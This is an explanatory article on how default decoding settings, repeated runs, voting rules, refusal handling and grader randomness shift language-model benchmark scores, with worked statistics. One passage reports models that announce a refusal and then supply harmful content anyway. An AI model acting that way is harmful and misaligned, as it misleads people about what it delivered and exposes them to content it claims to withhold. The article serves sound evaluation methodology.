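# How default decoding settings, majority voting and refusal filtering change language model evaluation results

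## What steps turn a model's answers into a reported score?

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator gives it a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks the responses and publishes a score, usually the percentage correct. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and government institutes use them to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and sometimes it declines to answer. The evaluator therefore has to decide how the model will generate its text, how many times to ask each question, and how to handle refusals and answers that disagree. Evaluators often leave some of these choices to their software's defaults, and the choices can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models in a ranking.

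### From probabilities to text

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends. When the temperature, $T$, is 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens and a higher one spreads it more evenly, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$.

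Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, sets all others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) states this rule formally. With $p = 0.8$ and the example at $T = 1$, the first two tokens remain, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed the method because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together likely enough to spoil text sampled without a cut-off. Temperature can change how many tokens top-p keeps. If the software applies the temperature first, then at $T = 0.5$ and $p = 0.7$ the leading token passes the threshold on its own, so the software always picks it.

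Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Evaluators usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. The sampling formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the top token. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, compares the two approaches to a quiz team that can either always submit the answer of the member with the best record or choose at random who answers, with the better members more likely to be chosen.

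Decoding settings such as temperature and top-p affect the choice of each token, and their effects accumulate. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, and one different token early on can change the reasoning that follows. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, doesn't guarantee the answer the model would reach most often, because many different texts can end in the same answer. It doesn't guarantee identical responses either. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. If the evaluator doesn't specify settings, defaults apply, and these differ between providers, models and software.

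### The stages of an evaluation

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents draft guidance from the US standards agency, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Within that, five steps lead from text to a number:

1. The evaluator chooses the settings: the prompt, the decoding settings, the provider and the number of times to ask.
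2. The model attempts each item. An item is one question, prompt or task. A run is one attempt at an item, or one pass through the whole set of items, under fixed conditions.
3. A scorer marks each response, by matching it against a reference answer, by running tests on it or by asking another model to judge it.
4. If the model attempted an item several times, a rule combines those runs into one score for the item.
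5. A second rule, usually the average, combines the items into the reported score.

Inspect's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, explicitly states the order of the last two steps. Terms vary by tool. Inspect uses "sample" for an item and "epoch" for a run, while NAAIMES uses "test item" and "trial".

Any of the five steps can change the result. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives a clear example for marking, from a benchmark for AI agents called AgentRewardBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

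### One item, five runs

A model might answer the same item five times and get it right three times. According to *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), evaluations typically look at a single output per example. Such an evaluation would score this item 1 or 0, depending on which answer it got. An evaluation that keeps all five answers must combine them, and the available rules give quite different results.

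| Rule | Score for the item | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0 or 1 | Was this attempt correct? |
| Average of five | 0.6 | How often is an attempt correct? |
| Majority vote | 1 | Did more than half the runs give the correct answer? |
| At least one success in two attempts | 0.9 | Would a second try help? |
| Success in both of two attempts | 0.3 | Can a user rely on it twice? |
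| Best of five | 1 | Did it ever succeed? |

The two middle values come from counting pairs of runs. Five runs make ten pairs, of which one contains only wrong answers and three contain only correct ones.

Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* lists all these ways of combining runs, with the average as the default. Another widely used tool, lm-evaluation-harness, keeps only the first run's score by default. An evaluator who runs every item five times without changing this setting uses about five times the compute but still gets a single-run score.

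Inspect distinguishes a plurality vote, which takes the most frequent result, from a majority vote, which requires more than half. If two of four runs succeed, there is no majority, and the software leaves the item unscored. The score can also depend on whether the vote is taken over the answers or over their marks. Suppose two of five runs give the correct answer and the other three give three different wrong ones. A plurality vote over the answers picks the correct one, but a plurality vote over the marks counts two ones and three zeros and returns 0. Inspect's built-in rules combine marks.

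### Success probability and the estimand

The success probability $q$ is the chance that a single run on a given item is correct. It can't be observed directly, and the average of 0.6 from the five answers is only a loose estimate of it. An item with $q = 0.6$ produces exactly three correct answers in five runs about 35% of the time, but an item with $q = 0.4$ also does so about 23% of the time. In the second case, the majority vote scores the item as correct even though the model usually gets it wrong.

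If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can read $q$ directly from the probability of the correct letter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using next-token probabilities to reduce the variance of an estimate, but advises against adjusting the temperature for that purpose. A lower temperature makes the answers more alike, but it also changes the probability of every token, which can change $q$, since $q$ depends on the settings as well as the model. Similarly, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that averaging over runs or fixing the random seed does not change the expected score, whereas lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote does.

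Statisticians have a word for what is at stake here. The estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. For $N$ items with success probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the average over runs and items estimates

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i,$$

the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen item succeeds. A majority vote over many runs instead approaches the share of items on which $q_i$ exceeds one half. More runs bring each figure closer to its own target, and the two targets stay apart. The distance can be large when the rule is generous. On tau2-bench, another agent benchmark, Huang found that counting success in at least one of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over counting a single attempt. The agents were no better; the number answered an easier question.

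NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which questions the benchmark's builders picked.

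NIST also shows that two tasks with the same average score can differ in how consistent models are from run to run. A set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (deciding whether an argument is valid). The models were more consistent on the penguin task, where the differences were between questions. Formal Fallacies therefore has more items with $q$ well away from 0 and 1, so a majority vote would probably raise its score more.

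### What counts as a refusal

Some responses are neither right nor wrong. A refusal is either the model declining the request or a block by the provider's safety filter. It differs from a wrong answer, where the model tried to answer. An unparseable answer may be right, but the scorer can't extract it. Researchers usually call it abstention when a model takes up the question but replies "I don't know".

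Published papers use these terms more loosely than defined here. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses "refusal" for any case where a model signals that it has not fully carried out an instruction, and separates "cannot" cases (missing knowledge or ability) from "should not" cases (mostly safety). NAAIMES uses the word only for cases caused by safeguards. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I can't answer" as abstention, along with detailed responses that address only part of a question. Readers therefore need to know which of these an evaluator counted in a "refusal rate".

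Papers also mark abstentions and other non-answers differently. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gives the same mark to a wrong answer, a response with no extractable answer, and a claim of insufficient evidence about a real-world fact from before the model's training cutoff. *DeclineCraft* (2026) counts an admission of missing knowledge on an answerable question as not attempted, but marks a response as wrong if it claims that the thing in question doesn't exist. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) poses every multiple-choice question in two versions, one with the correct option and one with another wrong option in its place, and only abstaining earns the mark in the second version.

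Models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classified responses by what they delivered. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, for 3,200 responses in total. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the evaluators received an error instead of a reply.

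A provider's block doesn't always look like an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three forms of refusal that users of its models can receive. A model's own refusal comes as ordinary text. If a safety classifier interrupts the model's output, the request still counts as successful, and the response, which may contain a few words of output, has a field giving "refusal" as the stop reason. If the input fails validation, the request fails with an error code. Evaluation software that checks only the text could mark the first two as wrong answers and set the third aside as a technical fault. Responses that hit the length limit are easy to confuse with refusals, as are the empty responses that models occasionally give; Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes both.

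### Where refusals can drop out

Refusals can be excluded from the calculation at any of the five steps. While choosing settings, an evaluator may reword the prompts until the model refuses less. NAAIMES allows this when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's ability, provided that the evaluator documents each change. During the runs, a second model, called a fallback, may answer requests that are refused or blocked when sent to the first. Anthropic recommends fallbacks to developers who build on its models, but in an evaluation a fallback puts another model's answer under the first model's name.

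At the marking stage, the scorer decides how each response counts. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* provides a "no answer" label for empty responses and detected refusals. These responses count as zero by default and stay in the denominator. A scorer can also mark a response as unscored, for example when a judge model's verdict is unreadable, and the score excludes unscored responses. In Inspect's example, a test with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict has an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two count. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* recorded 9,312 responses and similarly left the invalid ones out of its metrics.

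Combining runs can hide an exclusion. Suppose one of the two failures in the five-run example was a refusal and the scorer left it unscored. The item's average rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but Inspect still counts the item as scored because its coverage figures count items after the runs are merged. An item drops out of the final average only if none of its runs has a score. Counting refusals as zeros avoids the inflation, but the default averaging converts the "no answer" label to 0.0 before it computes the score, which makes refusals indistinguishable from wrong answers.

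## What do default decoding settings leave uncontrolled?

Because default settings differ between providers, models and software, the same evaluation code can sample from one model and decode greedily from another. Setting the temperature to 0 would make decoding greedy for every model, but several current models don't support this setting. Even for models that do, scores vary somewhat between repeated greedy runs, and on small tests this variation can exceed the gap between two competing models.

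### What "default" refers to

When a request doesn't specify a temperature, the provider's programming interface (its API) uses a default. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, tests every model at that model's API default, with an empty system prompt. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) also left the temperature to each provider for the 20 models it compared, and lists this as a limit on reproducibility. It couldn't have used a temperature of 0 for all of them, because one of the models, Kimi K2.6, doesn't accept that setting.

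Evaluators who run open models on their own hardware often follow the developer's recommended settings instead. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes a fixed order for finding them. For each model, the team first used the settings that the developer's technical report gives for benchmarks. If there were none, they used those on the model's download page or in its example code. If those were missing too, they used greedy decoding. This rule is sensible, but it can put sampled and greedy scores in the same results table. The team published every model's settings. Without them, a reader who sees only "developer-recommended settings" can't tell which scores are sampled and which are greedy.

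Services that sit between researchers and a model can also hide its decoding settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether documents were current. The researchers reached three commercial judges through a Kaggle service that chooses the temperature and seed itself and doesn't report them. They first reused replies from a pilot. When they requested those replies again, the scores changed on 7 to 12 of the 1,152 items for each commercial judge. None changed for a fourth judge, Gemma, which they ran through Google's API at temperature 0. Most of the pilot's replies came from an earlier form of the Kaggle request, which may also have changed scores. Because the temperature is hidden, nobody can tell how much of the change came from sampling.

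Leaving a parameter at its default sometimes has no effect on the results. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) set the temperature to 0 and left top-p and similar cut-offs at each model's default. The cut-offs then have no effect, because decoding at temperature 0 is greedy and always picks the most likely token, which top-p never removes.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

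Anthropic has withdrawn users' control over Claude's decoding settings in stages. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, a request could set the temperature or top-p, but not both. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, a request fails if it sets the temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens) to anything but the default. In its migration guide, Anthropic advises developers to omit these parameters and steer the model through the prompt, and notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

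OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores the three parameters for Opus 4.7 and returns a normal response rather than an error that an evaluator would notice. If someone requests temperature 0 this way, the model generates text at the default settings, but their log still records a temperature of 0. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 5, for which OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists effort as the remaining control.

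Effort determines how much work the model puts into a response, including how long it thinks, that is, how much reasoning it writes before its answer. It doesn't alter how token probabilities become text, so it isn't a decoding setting, but it has a default too, and that default has moved. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* and the migration guide together give this history:

| Model | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k | Behaviour when the request doesn't mention thinking or effort |
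|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepted | No thinking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Error | No thinking |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error | Thinking at high effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error | Thinking at medium effort; it can't be switched off |

Default thinking settings differ between versions, so an evaluator who changed only the model's name would have compared a model that didn't think with one that thought at high effort, and then with one that thought at medium effort. Specifying the effort level doesn't fully solve this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Intermediaries can also change the effort level. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its two effort parameters for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so identical code could test the same model at different effort levels before and after that date.

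Thinking effort can change scores far more than temperature does. On *Jais 3*'s Arabic test of long documents, the largest Jais model scored 25% with low-effort thinking and 77% with high. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, Claude Fable 5 produced about 900 tokens per question at its lowest effort and 10,900 at its highest.

### Greedy and sampled scores

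The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects scores as well as repeatability. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding generally scored higher than sampling on most of the tasks they tried. This may be because sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token that spoils a good solution. An unlikely token can also rescue a bad solution, but on items the model usually gets right, there are more good solutions to spoil than bad ones to rescue. Comparing one model's greedy score with another's sampled score therefore tends to favour the model that was decoded greedily.

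Song and colleagues' result may not hold for current models that reason at length, because they published in April 2025 and used GPT-4-Turbo as an example of a larger model. The result also describes only most tasks, so it's a poor basis for correcting any particular score. An evaluator who needs to know the difference for a given model has to run it under both settings.

Readers can rarely work out from a published score how much the settings contributed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an announced accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to evaluation settings but can't identify which ones are responsible, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature.

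The argument for evaluating models at their default settings is that the results reflect what people get. Most developers who call a model probably never change its temperature, and providers have an interest in choosing a default that works well. A score at temperature 0 describes a configuration that few of these developers will use. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test model safety, lists evaluating only with greedy decoding among the field's weaknesses. A model that behaves safely under greedy decoding may not do so in the sampled responses that users will see. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's choice between refusing and complying becomes less stable as the temperature rises.

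Default settings match only some users' experience. An API default with an empty system prompt reflects what developers get when they send requests without a system prompt or custom settings, but people who use a chat application get the prompt and settings the company chose for it. The default can also change while the model stays the same, and then the score changes too.

Fixed settings avoid that problem and suit experiments in which only one thing should vary, such as a comparison of a model before and after further training. They are less suitable for comparing different models than they seem, because the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness. At 0.7, a model that puts 99% of its probability on one token will hardly vary, while one that splits its probability evenly will vary a lot. Song and colleagues observed that alignment, the training that makes a model follow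 instructions and human preferences, can reduce the variance of sampled results. Temperature 0 makes every model choose its most probable token at each step, but the result doesn't measure the probability of success in ordinary use.

An evaluator whose ranking includes current Claude models has little choice but to use the default, since it is the only setting that all the models accept. The evaluator can still record what the default was on the day of the test, if the provider discloses it. For models that accept a temperature, running the same items with both the default and greedy decoding would show whether the choice matters, and usually costs little.

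### A safety grader at an unstated temperature

Default settings also affect the models that grade responses. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, a safety evaluation tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute has offered as free open-source software since September 2025. The institute describes the tool as a way to put its guides on safety evaluation and red teaming into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). A grader model in the tool marks each response as a pass or fail, and a developer might use these grades to decide whether to release a system.

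The tool called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Tamba repeated the same gradings and found that verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail changed between runs. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss. A single run can't show this variation because it gives each item a definite pass or fail.

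Tamba's full experiment used 690 API calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the number of verdicts that changed between runs but didn't eliminate them. With top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding by leaving only one token to choose, one or two of the seven borderline items still came out differently between runs. Evaluators can't set the temperature to 0 at all if their grader is Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how often the grader's verdicts change between runs alongside the scores.

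Seven borderline items don't show how often a grader changes its verdict across a whole test. Most responses are presumably clear passes or clear failures, and even a grader at temperature 1.0 may be consistent on those. But when a system's score is close to the pass mark, borderline items determine whether it passes, so inconsistent grading matters most in those cases.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 prompt-response pairs that the researchers had written to show different degrees of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It scored each pair five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores tracked the intended degree of sycophancy equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation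 of about 0.88. A high temperature therefore did little harm to averages over several gradings but made single verdicts much less reliable, and Tamba found that the safety tool used a single verdict per item.

Temperature 0 doesn't always bring the spread down that far. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, the judge Kimi K3 graded the same file of 100 replies four times at temperature 0 and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. A developer who ran only the first pass would have reported a usability rate 11 points higher than one who ran only the second. Across the last three passes, the verdict changed on 18 of the 100 replies. The judge reasoned at length before each verdict, sometimes using all 8,000 tokens it was allowed. Its prompt also contained several models' replies in shuffled order, so differences in the prompt may account for part of the variation.

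### Why greedy runs differ

*Machine Psychology* (2023), a guide to running psychological experiments on language models, recommended that researchers who need exact reproducibility use temperature 0 or assign a seed. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which makes no random draws, and a seed fixes the draws made in sampling, but neither fixes the arithmetic that produces the raw scores $z_i$.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions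 for every token.

The order of addition varies because providers process many users' requests together, in batches. A graphics chip splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses how to split the sum partly based on the size of the batch, which changes with traffic. A different split can slightly change the raw scores for an identical prompt. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has highlighted this dependence on batch size as a source of nondeterminism. The arithmetic can therefore be repeatable for a given batch and still look random to a user, who has no control over what other people are sending.

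Hardware and software versions have a similar effect, because different chips and different releases of the serving software can order operations differently. A large provider may send two identical requests to different machines. A routing service may even send them to different companies that host the same open model at different numerical precision. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) excludes Llama 3.1 8B from its measurement of greedy variation for this reason. The model's original answers were produced with another version of the serving software, so a second run would have mixed differences between versions with variation between runs.

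Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a rounding difference can still change its output when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Usually they aren't, and the difference has no effect. If their raw scores are 14.27 and 14.26, however, a shift of 0.02 in one of them is enough to reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token every time, and all the text after it can differ too. Under sampling, the same shift would change the two tokens' probabilities by about half a percentage point.

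Long responses offer more opportunities for this to happen. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing between two runs, then the chance that a response of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^L.$$

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of changing ($\varepsilon$), a five-token answer has a 0.05% chance of changing and a 2,000-token solution has an 18% chance. The true value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the model and the text, and many changes are rewordings that lead to the same answer. But because the chance of a change grows with length, multiple-choice letters are usually more stable than written-out reasoning.

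Measurements in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) fit this account. The researchers scored the same instruction repeatedly on three tasks and recorded the largest share of items that changed between any two runs. On two tasks with short answers, sorting questions by type and sorting bank customers' queries, the share was at most 1% in the first set of runs and rose to between 0.7% and 1.5% in a second set, under heavier and more varied server load. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems that require a written solution, it was 9.3% in the first set and 9.8% in the second. The researchers concluded that long outputs are the most sensitive to the other requests in the batch.

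Models that run on a single machine without other users should vary less, and they seem to. In the study of journal editorial work, models ran on a desktop workstation at temperature 0, and 15 combinations of model and task each ran with three seeds. Twelve combinations had identical scores all three times, and the other three differed by one violation. Private hardware therefore makes results nearly reproducible, but evaluators can't use it for models that are available only through an API.

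### How large the variation is

Greedy decoding can produce different results when a run is repeated with identical settings. Faghih and colleagues ran four model configurations twice on 902 GSM8K problems, each worded in several equivalent ways, for a total of 6,596 wordings. Between the two runs, 1.2% (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 2.3% (Gemma 3 4B) of outcomes changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes went about equally in both directions, so accuracy didn't shift systematically. In a smaller test over three benchmarks, repeated greedy runs differed on 0.2% to 4.9% of items.

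These numbers are modest, and other uncontrolled choices can matter more. When the same researchers sampled Qwen3 8B at a temperature of 0.7, its answers differed on 6.6% of repeated attempts at a set of factual questions, and on 17.2% of attempts when the wording also changed. An evaluator who eliminated all numerical noise but tested only one phrasing would still miss the larger effect of wording.

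Nearly 10% of GSM8K items changed in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, compared with about 2% in Faghih and colleagues' study. This is partly because the higher figure is the largest difference between any two of many runs, while the lower one comes from a single pair. The models also differed in ability. Accuracy in the self-improvement study ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% across runs, whereas the median model in Faghih and colleagues' main experiment scored about 94%. A model that solves nearly every problem has few items on which a small disturbance could change the result.

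Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) reported much larger effects in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, through providers' APIs and with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs, and the gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%. No model gave consistent outputs or accuracies on every task. The researchers suspect the cause is that providers pack several users' inputs together, which matches the batch explanation. Both figures are maxima over many combinations of model and task, so they describe the worst cases rather than typical variation.

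Small differences have more chances to grow when a system calls a model many times per item. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each configuration 30 times on six tasks, with 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, which are procedures such as asking the model to reason step by step or to search through several partial solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each had a nearly one in four chance of not showing the better one win. The best model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of paired runs.

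Potatmitis and colleagues also varied the temperature on a subset of strategies and tasks. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. They conclude that token-level sampling doesn't explain the instability. That's probably true for the setups they tested, but it shouldn't be extended to all evaluations. The sycophancy judge's scores varied about fourteen times as much at temperature 1.0 as at 0, and Tamba's grader also became steadier when the temperature fell. Temperature 0 helps most when the output is short and the model produces it in one go.

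#### The number of items

Most of the remaining differences between these studies come down to how many items a test has. If items change independently of one another, the variance of a single run's score on $N$ items with success probabilities $q_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i).$$

Each term is largest when $q_i$ is one half, so the standard deviation can't exceed $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points. The formula also relates the standard deviation to the other measure of variation that studies report, the share of items that change between two runs. Two runs disagree on an item with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, and the average of this over all items is the expected share that change, $f$. The standard deviation of the score is then $\sqrt{f/2N}$. Faghih and colleagues measured a share of 2.2% for Qwen3 8B, which gives a standard deviation of about 1 point on a test of 100 questions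 and 0.1 points on a test of 10,000.

*Jais 3* supplies data to set against this. The team ran each of its six models three times on the Arabic benchmarks, with recommended (mostly sampled) settings, and changed only the seed. The judges decoded greedily. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs, which sounds like a clean bill of health for single runs. But the benchmarks differ greatly in size:

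| Benchmark | Questions | Largest possible standard deviation | Average measured | Share of questions changing between two runs, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR-Ar (long documents) | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.1 points | about 19% |
| AraDiCE-Culture (Arab culture) | 180 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points | about 6% |
| IFEval-Ar (following instructions) | 404 | 2.5 points | 0.9 points | about 7% |
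| ArabicMMLU (school and university exams) | 14,455 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points or less | up to about 12% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the question counts come from before the team removed some flawed items and a standard deviation from three runs is imprecise. Still, it suggests that ArabicMMLU's score is stable even though individual answers change between runs. Perhaps one question in ten gets a different mark in the next run, but over thousands of questions the gains and losses cancel out. Averaging repeated runs on a small test also cancels some of this variation. The long-document test is unstable partly because it has only 100 questions and partly because the models seem to get many of them right only some of the time.

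The overall scores of more recent models are also far more stable than their scores on individual exams. On *JFinBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort had a standard deviation of 0.3 points overall and between 0.5 and 4.1 points on individual exams. On the tax exam, Claude Fable 5 at low effort scored 71.4% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 73.7% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A 2.3-point gap between single runs of the two models could easily be chance.

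The ceiling of $50/\sqrt{N}$ also applies to the disputed Claude 3.5 Sonnet score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard deviation of a single run is at most 3.6 points, and Epoch AI's average over 16 runs varies even less. A 10-point difference is therefore very unlikely to come from random variation between runs, which supports Epoch AI's view that the settings, broadly defined to include the prompt, were responsible.

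#### The metric

A percentage correct gives every item the same weight, so one changed answer on an $N$-item test moves the score by $1/N$. Other metrics can magnify the effect of a changed answer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, studied ratings based on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. Developers like to quote these ratings because they place a model on the same scale as human programmers. The rating depends on where the model would have finished among the human contestants, which depends on how many problems it solves and how many failed attempts it makes before solving them.

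The researchers ran each of five models three times on the same eight contests, with three solutions per problem. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, a range of 349 points. Under the rating formula, a contestant with that lead over another should finish ahead about 88% of the time, so the model's runs differed as much as two competitors of clearly different skill. Kimi K2's average rating varied much less, from 1,919 to 1,948.

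Eight contests of average length for the researchers' collection contain only about 56 problems, and a model may be able to solve just one or two problems in a hard contest. In one contest from the most difficult division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points between the runs. On a test scored by percentage correct, one problem out of 56 would change the score by less than 2 percentage points.

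Differences this large can reverse a ranking. MiniMax-M2 was nearly 470 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.1 in the first run but 97 points behind it in the third, on the same problems.

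## How much does averaging repeated runs improve a score?

If single runs can reverse a ranking, one remedy is to run every item several times and report the average. This makes a model's score on a particular set of questions much more precise. It adds less precision to an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, because most of that uncertainty usually comes from which questions are in the test. Averaging can also help a lot when comparing two models on the same questions.

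### Two sources of variance

Suppose the $N$ items in a test are a random sample from a large population of similar items, and the model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$. Across the population, these probabilities have a mean of $\mu$, which is the accuracy the evaluator wants to know, and a variance of $\sigma_b^2$, the between-item variance. This variance is large when the model nearly always solves some items and nearly always fails others.

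As before, a single run on item $i$ has a variance of $q_i(1-q_i)$. The average of this quantity over the items is the within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$. If the runs are independent, averaging $R$ of them divides the within-item variance by $R$. An item's average can then differ from $\mu$ because the item is unusually easy or hard, or because the runs went better or worse than $q_i$ would predict. These two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Averaging over $N$ independent items divides the total by $N$:

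$$\text{Variance of the score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

More items reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second. Averaging leaves the expected score at $\mu$ for any number of runs, whereas a majority vote estimates a different quantity.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. Suppose a model scores about 72% on a 100-item test, with a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.05. The standard error is 4.5 percentage points with one run per item, 4.0 with five, and 3.9 with an unlimited number. Going from one run to five takes 400 extra answers and lowers the standard error by half a point. Using those 400 answers on new items instead would lower it to 2.0.

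Lowering the temperature reduces the noise between runs without the extra compute of averaging, but it mostly moves variance from within items to between items. With right-or-wrong marks, the two variances always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the accuracy. Unless accuracy changes, any reduction in the within-item variance therefore increases the between-item variance by the same amount. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a true/false test with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. One greedy run is then no more precise than one sampled run, and further greedy runs don't improve the precision.

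Ning, Li and Kong (2026) found much the same in practice in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, which compared two ways for a model to plan its web searches before answering a question. Repeated answers based on the same documents disagreed 14.3% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 3.4% at temperature 0, but the standard error of the comparison was nearly the same (2.36 points at 0.7 and 2.38 at 0).

Averaging also can't remove the effect of anything that stays the same in every run. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts the temperature and the scoring method among these fixed effects. For example, averaging a hundred runs at one temperature gives a precise score for that temperature only.

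### New items or a fixed benchmark

The standard errors above are for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar items. Benchmark accuracy covers only the fixed set of items in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no error and the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NR)$. In the example, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is 2.2 points with one run and 1.0 with five, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

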